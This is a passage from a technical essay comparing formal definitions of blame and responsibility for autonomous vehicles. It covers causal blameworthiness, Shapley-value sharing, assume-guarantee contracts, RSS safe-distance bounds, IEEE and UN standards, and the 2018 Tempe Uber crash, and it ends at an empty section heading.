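Both numbers depend on the causal model chosen. Suppose that two children, Suzy and Billy, throw stones at a bottle, and either stone would have broken it. In a simple model, each throw has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If a more detailed model includes the fact that Suzy's stone hit first, Billy's throw has a degree of 0 and Suzy's has a degree of either 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the model allows a case in which Billy throws and misses despite his perfect aim. Halpern regards this dependence as an advantage because it turns an argument about causation into one about which model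 describes the world better, which people already argue about in court. But it is less convenient for a developer who wants to know, before putting a car on the road, how blame would be assigned.

### What it would have cost to act differently

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out what else the agent could have done and what it would have had to sacrifice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) include both in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. In their example, Bob could have saved Tom's life only by giving up his own. Bob did nothing and Tom died. Tom's death depended on Bob's choice, but few people would blame Bob.

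Their definition compares the agent's act $a$ with an alternative $a'$:

$$\max(P_a - P_{a'},\, 0)\times\frac{N-\max(c_{a'}-c_a,\,0)}{N}$$

where

- $P_a$ and $P_{a'}$ are the probabilities of the harm after each act;
- $c_a$ and $c_{a'}$ are the expected costs of each act, such as effort, time or danger;
- $N$ is a number larger than the cost of any available act, which sets how much costs count as an excuse.

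The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the largest value that any alternative gives.

In an invented example, a ball rolls into the road and the driver of an approaching car carries on at the same speed. The driver could have braked hard, which might have hurt a passenger, or swerved into a hedge, which would have damaged the car.

| | Chance of hitting a child | Cost | Blameworthiness if $N=10$ | Blameworthiness if $N=100$ |
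|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.30 | 0 | – | – |
| Brake hard | 0.05 | 2 | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 | 0.25 × 0.98 = 0.245 |
| Swerve | 0 | 6 | 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.30 × 0.94 = 0.282 |

If $N$ is 10, the driver's blameworthiness is 0.20, for failing to brake. If $N$ is 100, costs hardly matter and the driver's blameworthiness is 0.28, for failing to swerve. So $N$ affects both what the driver should have done and how blameworthy the driver is for not doing it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the weight given to cost is somewhat subjective. English judges also have to choose how much weight to give cost when they separate reasonable precautions from extraordinary ones.

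Blameworthiness always concerns a particular outcome. Suppose six people will die if a bystander doesn't pull a lever. Pulling it cuts the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2 but can't save the other five. If pulling the lever has no downside, a bystander who doesn't pull it has a blameworthiness of 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for the other five.

### Groups that could have coordinated

This definition goes wrong when many agents each make a small difference. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen by a lake whose fish will die out if at least 10 fishermen overfish. Each believes that at least 10 others will almost certainly overfish, so they all overfish and the fish die out. No fisherman could have expected to change the result by holding back, so each has a blameworthiness close to 0. Their beliefs can't be called unreasonable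 either, because they were correct.

Friedenberg and Halpern solve this by starting with the group. The fishermen could have lobbied for a legal limit, fined each other or installed sensors to monitor the catch. Group blameworthiness uses the same formula as before, but it compares what happened with what the group could have brought about by coordinating, and the cost includes the cost of coordinating. If no two fishermen speak the same language, that cost is extremely high and the group's blameworthiness is close to 0. If a system of fines would have been effective at low cost, the group's blameworthiness is high.

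They then divide the group's blame among its members using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out the gains from cooperation. Imagine that the members join a coalition one at a time. Each new member raises the coalition's blameworthiness by some amount, because a larger coalition can do more. A member's share is the average of this amount over every order in which the members could join. This is the only method that meets three conditions:

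- The shares add up to the blame of the whole group.
- Renaming the members doesn't change their shares.
- If a member adds at least as much to every coalition in one scenario as in another, the member's share is at least as large.

Friedenberg and Halpern describe a seven-member committee that fails to pass a bill everyone wants. The bill needs four votes in favor, but five members vote no. One of those five believes each of the other members has a 60% chance of voting yes, and that members can raise those chances by pressuring each other. Given her beliefs, the group's blameworthiness is 0.390 and her own share is 0.073. If changing her own vote cost her 500 units instead of 2,000, her share would be 0.120. If she instead thought each of the others had only a 40% chance of voting yes, her share would be 0.125, because it would be more important for her to act.

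A member who held the same beliefs but voted yes still gets a share of 0.022, because she too could have pressured the others. Under RSS, by contrast, a driver who has met every duty bears no fault. Each committee member's share is based on that member's own beliefs, so the shares add up to the group's blame only if those beliefs are all the same.

Some philosophers doubt that group blame can always be divided among the group's members. Friedenberg and Halpern cite one who compares group blame to the flavor of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine rather than from a fixed contribution by each.

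### Cars that plan around their own responsibility

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the Shapley value to agents whose actions have uncertain results. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow. Neither brakes, so they crash. If car 1 had braked, it would still have had a 0.2 chance of sliding into the junction, while car 2 would have had a 0.6 chance if it had braked.

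To measure what each car contributed, Mu and Najib hold some cars to what they did and suppose that the rest do whatever makes a crash least likely:

| Cars that still don't brake | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only car 1 | 0.6 |
| Only car 2 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

Car 1's failure to brake raises the chance of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6 if car 2 brakes, and from 0.2 to 1 if car 2 doesn't. Its degree of responsibility is the average of these two increases:

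$$\tfrac12(0.6-0.12)+\tfrac12(1-0.2)=0.64$$

The same calculation gives car 2 a degree of 0.24. Together they bear 0.88. Nobody bears the remaining 0.12, because a crash would have been that likely even if both had braked.

Car 1 bears more responsibility because it was more likely to be able to stop. That seems fair if the difference is due to bad luck, but it also lets bad brakes reduce a car's responsibility. If car 1's chance of sliding had also been 0.6, its degree of responsibility would have been only 0.32. An owner who let the brakes wear out would benefit, unless the model also included the decision not to repair them.

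Mu and Najib then consider agents that take their future responsibility into account. Each agent maximizes its expected payoff minus $\lambda$ times its degree of responsibility, where $\lambda$ sets how much responsibility matters to it. Suppose that car 2 is not going to brake. Braking reduces car 1's degree of responsibility from 0.64 to 0, so car 1 brakes if doing so lowers its expected payoff by less than $0.64\lambda$. If instead car 1 is not going to brake, car 2 brakes only if doing so lowers its expected payoff by less than $0.24\lambda$. It makes some sense for car 2 to have a weaker incentive, because its braking is less likely to work. Mu and Najib also show how to compute Nash equilibria for such agents, meaning combinations of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own.

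### Blame for a broken contract

None of these numbers depends on what the agent had a duty to do. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) presents a logic that distinguishes agents who brought something about, those who did so knowingly and those who did so intentionally. Whether they deserve blame or praise also depends on what they ought to have done.

Engineers who build systems from many components write these duties down in advance. An assume-guarantee contract gives a component one assumption and one guarantee, which together form the conditional specification $A \Rightarrow G$. The natural rule for blame is that a component is at fault if it broke its guarantee while its assumption held.

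*Well-typed programs can't be blamed* (Wadler and Findler, 2007) uses a rule like this for functions in a program. Suppose a function's contract is to return a non-negative whole number whenever it receives one, and the function subtracts 2 from its input. If it receives 1, it returns −1 and is at fault. If it receives −5, the code that called it is at fault. No general procedure can tell in advance whether an arbitrary function will keep such a contract, so the program checks each input and output as it runs.

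Their main theorem concerns programs that combine typed and untyped code. A type, such as "integer", describes the values that a piece of code accepts or returns, and a type checker can confirm before the program runs that typed code matches its types. Untyped code has no such check, so the program tests values as they pass between the two. Wadler and Findler proved that when one of these tests fails, the fault never lies with the more precisely typed side. For example, if untyped code passes the value "true" to a typed function that adds 1 to an integer, the untyped code is at fault. The programmer of the typed code therefore knows before the program runs that this code will never be to blame for a type mismatch, though it can still contain other mistakes, such as adding 1 where it should add 2.

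This kind of blame shows programmers where to look for a mistake, and it doesn't require anyone to have behaved badly. In Java, for instance, any variable that refers to an object can hold "null", meaning no value. Newer languages such as Kotlin require programmers to mark where null may occur. Wadler's *Recent papers* describes a 2025 study of what happens when the two kinds of code interact. The blame always falls on the less precisely typed side, which is the older language, even though the older code followed its own language's rules.

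Breaking a contract doesn't necessarily make a component liable for the damage. A driver with an expired license who is hit from behind while waiting at a red light has broken a duty, but the breach made no difference to the crash. *Causality Analysis in Contract Violation* (Gössler, Le Métayer and Raclet, 2010) therefore defines liability as requiring both a fault and a causal link from the fault to the damage. *A general framework for blaming in component-based systems* (Gössler and Le Métayer, 2015) tests for this link by taking the record of a single failed run and determining what would have happened if a given component had behaved correctly.

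*Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) describes how this line of work carries out the test. The investigator replaces the recorded actions of the faulty components with actions that their contracts allow. If the failure disappears, those components were a necessary cause of it. But correcting one component also changes what the others receive, so they might have acted differently too. The paper cites a published counterexample in which the method misses some causes for this reason.

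### One crash under each definition

These definitions disagree about the crash from the previous section. Two cars are about 111 m apart when the front driver brakes at 10 m/s², above the assumed limit of 8 m/s². The rear driver brakes at 4 m/s², the weakest response the rules permit, and hits the car in front. Either driver could have prevented the crash, the front driver by keeping to the limit or the rear driver by braking slightly harder.

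To apply the contract rule, suppose the front driver guarantees never to brake harder than 8 m/s², whatever the rear driver does. The rear driver guarantees not to hit the front car, assuming the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s².

Calculating the degree of blame also requires the drivers' beliefs, which are invented here. The rear driver thinks there is a 1% chance that the front driver will brake at 10 m/s². The front driver thinks there is a 20% chance that the rear driver will respond as weakly as the rules permit. Both know that they will crash only if the front driver brakes that hard and the rear driver responds that weakly.

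| Definition | Front driver | Rear driver |
|---|---|---|
| RSS | At fault | At fault |
| Assume-guarantee contract | At fault | Not at fault |
| Degree of responsibility (Chockler and Halpern) | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of blame (Chockler and Halpern) | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Shapley share (Mu and Najib) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under RSS, the rear driver is also at fault for not braking harder, but the contract assigns the rear driver no blame because the front driver's hard braking makes the rear driver's assumption false. The rear driver would be blameless even after accelerating into the other car. A second contract with a weaker assumption, similar to the fallback rules of Eberhart and colleagues, could fix this.

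The rear driver's degree of blame depends on when one measures their beliefs. It is 0.01 before anyone brakes. A second later, the rear driver can see how fast the front car is slowing down. If they think there is a 90% chance that it is braking at 10 m/s², their degree of blame for braking gently is 0.9.

Now suppose that the rear vehicle is a loaded truck that can't brake any harder. Its driver is blameless under both RSS and the contract. The degree of blame for braking at 4 m/s² is 0, because the driver had no alternative. But the driver could have followed at 125 m, which would have been far enough, so the degree of blame for following at 111 m is still 0.01. By the same reasoning, the driver has some degree of blame for making the trip at all. Causal definitions assign a positive degree of blame to almost any choice that might end in harm, and that number alone doesn't show which risks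 are acceptable, whereas RSS uses the safe distance to set the limit.

The causal approach does better if the front driver braked hard to avoid hitting a child. The front driver is still at fault under RSS and the contract, because both limit braking to 8 m/s² without exceptions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition takes into account that braking at 8 m/s² would have prevented the crash between the cars but led the front driver to hit the child. If hitting the child has a cost of 9 and $N$ is 10, the front driver's blameworthiness falls from 0.2 to 0.02. An engineer could add an exception for children to the rules, but would have to think of it beforehand, along with every other good reason to brake hard.

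The definitions also differ in whether they can divide blame between the parties. Under RSS and under contracts, several parties can be at fault, but none is more at fault than another. Neither could produce a verdict like the one in the German case of the running pedestrian, who accepted half the blame. The Shapley value does give each party a share. A court may still not use these shares to decide who pays first. Friedenberg and Halpern note that the law sometimes lets a victim recover the full damages from any one of the guilty parties, who must then try to recover the others' portions.

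### Computing the verdict before acting

To avoid blame, an agent has to know before it acts whether it would be blamed. With RSS, this takes little more than comparing distances for one pair of cars at a time. With types, the type checker determines this before the program starts. Gössler and Le Métayer's causal test, however, requires a record of the failure, so it can only be used afterward.

An agent can compute its degree of blame before acting, since the definition uses only what the agent believes at that point. But it needs a causal model of the situation, and the computation can be very slow. Chockler and Halpern show that finding a degree of responsibility is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, a standard class of difficult search problems, even if every variable has only two possible values. The Shapley value involves every possible coalition, so with 30 agents, each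 agent's share depends on more than 500 million coalitions of the others. Mu and Najib prove that their calculations need only a moderate amount of memory, but they may still be slow.

### What a reasonable agent would believe

If an agent's own beliefs determine its blame, ignorance is an excuse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a driver who has had several beers, sincerely believes an accident is unlikely and runs over a pedestrian. They also describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warnings. In both cases they would replace the agent's actual beliefs with those it should have had. Their formula works with any set of probabilities, so it doesn't determine which set to use. Chockler and Halpern point out that different legal theories have used what the agent believed before acting, what it should have believed then, and what it believed afterward.

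The problem is worse for a self-driving car, because its developer writes the software that produces its beliefs. If the developer makes the car more optimistic about other drivers, its degree of blame falls without any change in how it drives. So someone other than the developer has to decide what a reasonable car would believe. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest using society's view of what a reasonable agent should believe, but they don't say how to find that out.

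For the crash above, reasonable beliefs would have to include how often drivers on that kind of road brake harder than 8 m/s² and how often the driver behind reacts slowly. A behavioral bound in RSS is a much cruder version of the same information. It separates behavior a driver must allow for from behavior a driver may ignore, but gives no probabilities. A regulator who wanted to use degrees of blame would need a probability for each kind of behavior, and would then have to decide how much blame is acceptable.

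## Who sets the bounds on other agents' behavior, and how?

Whoever chooses a bound on other agents' behavior has to balance how much real behavior the safety proof covers against how timidly the agent must drive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. Other engineers use the term "permissiveness" for how much freedom to act a safety rule leaves the agent.

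In the earlier example of two cars at 30 m/s, raising the bound on the front car's braking from 8 to 10 m/s² lengthens the safe distance from 111.4 m to 122.6 m. Removing the bound lengthens it to 167.6 m. If cars are 5 m long, a lane carries about 930 cars an hour at the shortest distance and about 630 at the longest. The lane would carry about 2,160 if everyone kept a gap of 1.5 seconds, and many human drivers keep a shorter one.

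Drivers can also be too cautious about other things. For example, a driver might decide never to affect anyone else, and change lanes only when the gap is so large that nobody has to adjust. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this as a valid reading of the duty of care but reject it as useless, because the car would block traffic.

Extreme caution can make a car less safe. According to *Don't double it* (2026), a paper on predicting hidden road users, early planning software assumed that an infinitely long vehicle might emerge at top speed from behind any obstruction. Cars that plan for this can get stuck in dense traffic, or become so unpredictable that they endanger others. Caution doesn't help if the worst case includes malice. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022), a survey, points out that a car would have a collision every few seconds if every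 nearby driver wanted to ram it.

### Ice, slopes and better brakes

The bounds in RSS also depend on the road. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), which Intel funded, calculates the safe distance between two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a response time of half a second. The table shows some of the results, with braking in units of g (9.81 m/s²).

| Weakest braking by the car behind | Distance if the car ahead brakes at up to 1 g | Distance if its braking has no limit |
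|---|---|---|
| 0.6 g | 40.5 m | 72.4 m |
| 0.4 g | 70.3 m | 102.2 m |
| 0.3 g | 100.1 m | 131.9 m |
| 0.1 g | 338.2 m | 370.0 m |
| 0.05 g | 695.3 m | 727.2 m |

Removing the limit on the car ahead adds about 32 m to the required distance in every row, while poor grip under the car behind adds up to 655 m. At this speed, the assumption about the road therefore matters far more than the assumption about the other driver. Koopman and colleagues remark that nobody would tolerate a kilometer between cars on a warm summer day, so a single worst-case distance for all weather would be unreasonable.

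Neither assumption is certain to hold. Most vehicles can't brake harder than 1 g, but owners fit better brakes and tires, and a boulder that falls onto the road can stop a car faster than any brakes. Manufacturers could enforce the bound by limiting how hard cars can brake, but those cars would then hit things they could otherwise have avoided. The car behind might also have worn or overheated brakes, or be driving on ice right beside the cleared tracks that the car ahead is using.

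In the worst case, no following distance is enough. Koopman and colleagues imagine a steep valley with ice at the bottom. The first car slides down one side and partway up the other. The second car starts down on dry pavement, reaches the ice and can't stop either. The first car then slides backward and hits it.

Koopman and colleagues also corrected the distance formula for a car that has better brakes than the one ahead. The original formula compares only the places where the two cars stop. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s and the front car brakes at 5 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of one second and then brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a distance of 9.6 m, which places the rear car's stopping point just at the front car's bumper. But the cars would collide before stopping, about 0.8 s after the rear car began braking, while it was still 5.5 m/s faster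 than the front car.

The gap is smallest at the moment when the two speeds are equal, because until then the rear car is closing in. The distance therefore has to cover the ground that the rear car gains during the response time, plus the ground it gains from then until the speeds match. In the earlier notation, this is

$$(v_r-v_f)\rho+\tfrac12(a+b_{\max})\rho^2+\frac{\big(v_r-v_f+(a+b_{\max})\rho\big)^2}{2(b_{\min}-b_{\max})}$$

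In the example it comes to 4 + 10.7 = 14.7 m. The correction applies only if the rear car has better brakes and is faster at the end of the response time. The driver then has to keep the larger of the two distances.

### Different bounds for different conditions

Koopman and colleagues deal with ice and slopes by using many sets of bounds. They divide the car's operational design domain, the full range of conditions in which it is meant to drive, into small parts. Each part has its own limits on grip, braking and so on, and they calculate the worst case separately for each. One part might cover driving at 54 to 56 mph on a flat, dry, divided highway, and another might cover icy hills in general. If the car is outside every part, it falls back on a defensive maneuver, usually stopping.

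A further split is worth the work only if it allows much shorter distances in some common situation. The car must also be able to detect which part it is in, so it might have to test its brakes occasionally.

The bounds can depend on expectations as well as physics. If drivers assumed that every parked car hid a child, traffic would be gridlocked day and night. Koopman and colleagues would instead have the software estimate how likely a child is to run out, with a low estimate in the middle of the night and a higher one when children are nearby. If a ball rolls into the street, the software should slow the car to a crawl because a child is likely to follow. It could similarly raise its estimate of hidden pedestrians around a stadium when a World Cup match ends.

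These measures make the proofs usable, because the distances are both safe and tolerable within each set of conditions. But the proofs now depend on the car choosing the right set. A car that mistakes an icy road for a dry one will keep 40 m where it might need 700. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that this could look like moving the uncertainty around, but they argue that it separates what engineers can prove from what they can only estimate, and that each small set of conditions can be tested on a track. They leave the mathematics of switching between sets for future work. Until someone works it out, part of the statistical problem that RSS was supposed to remove from driving decisions remains.

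### A standard without numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to choose the values, but an engineering body has so far come closest to an agreed list of assumptions. In April 2022 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published IEEE 2846-2022, a standard on what developers of automated vehicles must assume about other road users. In a presentation of the final draft, IEEE (2022) defined reasonably foreseeable behavior as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This definition is based on likelihood, so it can include unlawful behavior. The standard's scenarios include pedestrians who cross against the signal and drivers who ignore a red light.

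For each scenario, the standard lists the quantities that need a limit. When a car follows another vehicle, the only such quantity is how hard the vehicle ahead might brake. When a car drives beside someone, the list includes the other person's sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time. But the standard gives the limits as symbols without values, such as $\beta_{\max}$ for the hardest braking, and sets no criteria for passing or failing. One developer could assume 5 m/s² and another 10 m/s², and both could claim to comply if each could defend its figure as reasonably foreseeable.

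IEEE's presenters found only two relevant numbers in existing regulations. A German regulation let automated vehicles assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². A UN regulation on automated lane keeping treated braking above 5 m/s² by the automated car as an emergency maneuver, which gives little indication of what other drivers might do. The German figure would change the verdict in the earlier crash, in which the front driver braked at 10 m/s². That driver would have been within the bound, and the driver behind would have been following too closely at 111 m.

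IEEE (2025) describes IEEE 3321, published in April 2025, which gives guidance on how to find values for the limits, update them as a situation unfolds and check them against the car's resulting behavior. The amendment IEEE 2846a followed in May 2026 and covers more scenarios and more kinds of road user. IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, states that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system.

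Companies set the bounds. IEEE's (2026) status report lists eight voting members: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Regulators occasionally attend as observers. This makes some sense, because these companies have much of the data and know what their software can use. But they decide together which limits a car needs, then each chooses its own numbers, and the people who would be hit if a number were too low have no vote. The companies also gain little legal protection. The standard specifies no numbers, so a court would still have to decide whether the one a company chose was reasonable.

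### Limits from real traffic

One way to set a bound is to measure how people behave on the road. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal did this for four of the IEEE scenarios in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023). They used almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. The recordings contain 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A program treated each car in turn as the automated one, identified the scenarios it was involved in and recorded how everyone around it moved. Certad and colleagues then used the highest recorded value of each quantity as its bound.

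In 328 cases of a car following another vehicle, the hardest braking by the vehicle ahead was 2.01 m/s², a quarter of the bound in the RSS example. The next table shows the effect of this difference at 50 km/h, with the example's response time, acceleration and braking for the rear car.

| Hardest braking assumed of the vehicle ahead | Safe distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|
| 2.01 m/s² (hardest on the campus) | 8.8 m |
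| 8 m/s² (RSS example) | 39.0 m |
| 10 m/s² (German regulation) | 41.4 m |
| No limit | 51.1 m |

The 8.8 m includes Koopman and colleagues' correction, without which the distance would be only 3.1 m. A driver who relied on the campus figure would have less than a quarter of the necessary room if the car ahead braked at 8 m/s² to avoid hitting a child. The campus figure is probably low because no driver in those 328 cases had an emergency. Certad and colleagues offer their values to developers for setting up tests and for defining the limits within which a car operates safely. The braking figure might be adequate for testing ordinary traffic, but it would be dangerous as a safety bound.

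The table also shows that a more cautious braking bound adds less following distance at city speeds. Replacing the 8 m/s² bound with no limit adds 12 m at 50 km/h, compared with 56 m at 30 m/s (108 km/h). A regulator could therefore set a more cautious bound on city streets than on highways.

Another drawback of using the highest recorded value is that it depends on how long someone records, because more data can raise it but never lower it. If the next vehicle comes from the same traffic as the 328 in the recordings, it has a 1 in 329 chance of braking harder than all of them. So the campus maximum is roughly the 99.7th percentile.

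A developer could instead choose a percentile deliberately. More data would then make the bound more accurate without steadily raising it, and a single extreme measurement couldn't determine it. For example, the literature review that accompanies the IEEE standard includes a top speed of 12.4 m/s for a pedestrian running across an intersection, which is about as fast as Usain Bolt has ever run. If that were the bound, drivers would have to allow for any pedestrian at an intersection running that fast.

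The choice of percentile also determines how often the assumption will be false. Suppose a car starts following a new vehicle ten times an hour. With a bound at the 99.7th percentile, a vehicle ahead will exceed it about once every 33 hours. At the 99.99th percentile, it will happen about once every thousand hours. Most of these cases won't end in a crash, because the car behind will usually be farther back or brake harder than the rules require. But if the bound alone had to achieve the target of $10^{-9}$ per hour, no more than one case in ten billion could exceed it. Three hours of video is too little data to estimate a value that rare.

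The result also depends on which driving data the developer counts. Hard braking takes up so little of all driving time that almost any bound looks generous if every second counts, but braking at 8 m/s² may be quite ordinary when the data include only emergencies.

The developer has a great deal of control over measured bounds, because it chooses where and when to measure and which percentile and unit to use. The remaining risk falls on whoever is nearby when someone does something unusual, possibly for a good reason.

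### Whatever the law permits

Traffic law already sets bounds on how road users may behave, so nobody has to measure them. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) defines a car as legally safe if it never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. The method adds a layer of software around whatever program plans the car's movements. This layer works out everywhere that other road users could lawfully be over the next few seconds and checks that the planned path avoids those places. If it can't confirm this, the car carries out a fallback plan that the layer has already checked. In tests on recorded city traffic, the car followed only safe paths, even when the planning program ignored other traffic.

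The predictions of CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a tool from the same research group in Munich, include full acceleration, full braking and any lane change, within the limits of physics and the traffic rules. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, extended such predictions to road users who might be hidden from view. The group leaves out unlawful behavior because, according to *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*, allowing for everything others could possibly do would block too much of the road.

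The law sets sharp limits on some behavior, such as speed or crossing at a red light. But in an emergency, it allows a driver to brake as hard as the car can. The method therefore has to assume that the car ahead may brake fully, which makes it stricter than RSS with a bound of 8 m/s². It is more lenient than the IEEE standard about people who cross at a red light, at least until they do so.

Once the software detects that someone has broken a rule, it stops assuming that this person will obey it. It then has to allow for more possible actions by that person, which leaves the car less room to drive in. Dropping the assumption helps a lot with a pedestrian who is already crossing against the signal, but less when the violation comes into view late. In the Chichester case, a van that relied on the speed limit could already have been in the road when the speeding motorcycle came into view.

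"Legal safety" also requires less than courts do. In the case of the running pedestrian, the German court required the driver to react before the man had breached his duty, because he was already likely to do so. Software that waits for a violation would react too late to satisfy that court. To match the law more closely, it would also have to recognize signs that someone is about to break a rule, and those signs are harder to specify than a speed limit.

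Legislators set the bounds on other agents' behavior, but the engineers who translate the rules into mathematics have to settle whatever the rules leave vague. The survey *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* notes that verifying a car against law-abiding traffic appeals to manufacturers because the car should then bear no liability. The legal risk falls on those who break the rules, but everyone nearby, including the car's passengers, is still at physical risk.

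The more recent *SanDRA* (2025) applies the same kind of check to a large language model's driving decisions, verifying them against predictions of what other agents may do. The guarantee again covers only behavior consistent with the assumed traffic rules.

### A competent and careful driver

Regulators have mostly described how well an automated car must drive instead of listing what other road users might do. The car should avoid a collision if a competent and careful human driver could have avoided it, and is excused if such a driver could not have. This standard indirectly sets bounds on other people's behavior.

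Guidance for UN Regulation 157, the lane-keeping regulation that IEEE's presenters cited, quantifies this driver's reactions. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 s to recognize the danger and another 0.75 s to start braking, and then brakes at up to 0.774 g. If a car pulls in 10 m ahead while traveling 10 m/s slower, the collision comes one second later, before the model driver starts braking, so the automated car is not expected to avoid it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains a similar standard without numbers. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

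In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones, lists two instruments, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft's central principle is that a system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. UN News (2026) expected the rules to take effect within about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. The dates may refer to different instruments. Some countries, including Canada, must also put the rules into their own law before they apply there.

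The new rules don't define the model driver with a formula. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft relied on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a vehicle is safe enough, rather than a single measure of performance. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) also describe a preference for safety cases, company safety management and on-road monitoring over pass/fail tests. In practice, a manufacturer will probably propose its own bounds on other people's behavior and defend them to an authority or auditor.

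This suits Koopman and colleagues' approach, since a manufacturer can argue for different bounds on ice and on dry highways. But it is far from what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hoped for, because their "utopia" result requires road users to stay within the bounds that others assume. Road users can't do that deliberately if each manufacturer assumes different bounds that nobody else knows.

The UN rules also limit overly cautious driving, since the draft regulation had a clause against unreasonable disruption of traffic. GlobalAutoRegs records a May 2026 revision of the guidance on this clause. The revision clarifies that a car may still interact with traffic normally, for example by using an on-ramp or slowing for a traffic light, even if others technically have to respond. A car that refused to change lanes whenever someone might have to adjust would be hard to defend under such a clause.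 GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes the guidance as a draft, with further work due in September.

Under this standard, the remaining risk is of collisions that even a competent and careful human could not have prevented. The victims bear this risk unless national law makes someone else pay. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, urged regulators to keep responsibility and liability clear. Automated cars could avoid some of these collisions, because a computer can start braking in well under 1.15 seconds. For this reason, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest setting a shorter response time for automated cars than for people. The UN wording makes human performance a minimum, so regulators can demand more, but a manufacturer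 could argue that a crash no careful human would have avoided was not an unreasonable risk.

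## Is an agent that is never at fault also safe?

Driverless cars have now driven enough miles on public roads that the promise of never being at fault can be tested against their record. In three crashes, a driverless car hit a pedestrian after someone had broken a rule or done something unexpected. Each crash raises a different problem for a rule that considers only who was at fault.

### Tempe, 2018

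On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then about 110 m away, travelling at 44 mph. It needed about 48 m to stop, assuming a one-second response time and braking at 7 m/s², the most Uber's software could apply.

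The car didn't brake because the software kept changing Herzberg's label, from vehicle to unknown object, back to vehicle, and later to bicycle. Every change erased the record of her movement, so the software often treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. It assumed no destination for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross the road, but only if it labeled them as pedestrians continuously, and it never labeled Herzberg as one. According to an earlier NTSB document, which Fortune (2019) quoted, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

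When the software did detect an emergency, it delayed braking for a second because Uber was worried about false alarms. At that speed, a car travels 20 m in that time. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. A human operator was supposed to intervene, but her phone had distracted her.

Uber's software in effect used the behavioral bound that pedestrians cross at crosswalks. Herzberg crossed elsewhere, which exceeded the bound and also broke Arizona law. Under a conditional specification with that assumption, the car did nothing wrong. Under RSS it would have been at fault, because a driver must brake for a pedestrian who steps out if there is room to stop, and this car had more than twice the room it needed. It also did worse than a competent and careful driver, since the NTSB found that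 an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A company that sets its own bounds can therefore blame other people for crashes that result from gaps in its software.

The NTSB does not assign fault. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing as contributing factors. Uber then changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a crash is unavoidable.

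RSS wouldn't necessarily have required that last change. Suppose a car traveling at 20 m/s starts to brake 25 m from a pedestrian, and the rules require braking of at least 4 m/s². At 4 m/s² the car hits the pedestrian at 14 m/s, and at 7 m/s² it hits them at 7 m/s. The duty of evasive effort covers only maneuvers that avoid the collision, so it doesn't require the driver to brake at 7 m/s². A driver who brakes at 4 m/s² has therefore met every duty, even though the pedestrian is much more likely to die than if the driver had braked at 7 m/s².

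### San Francisco, 2023

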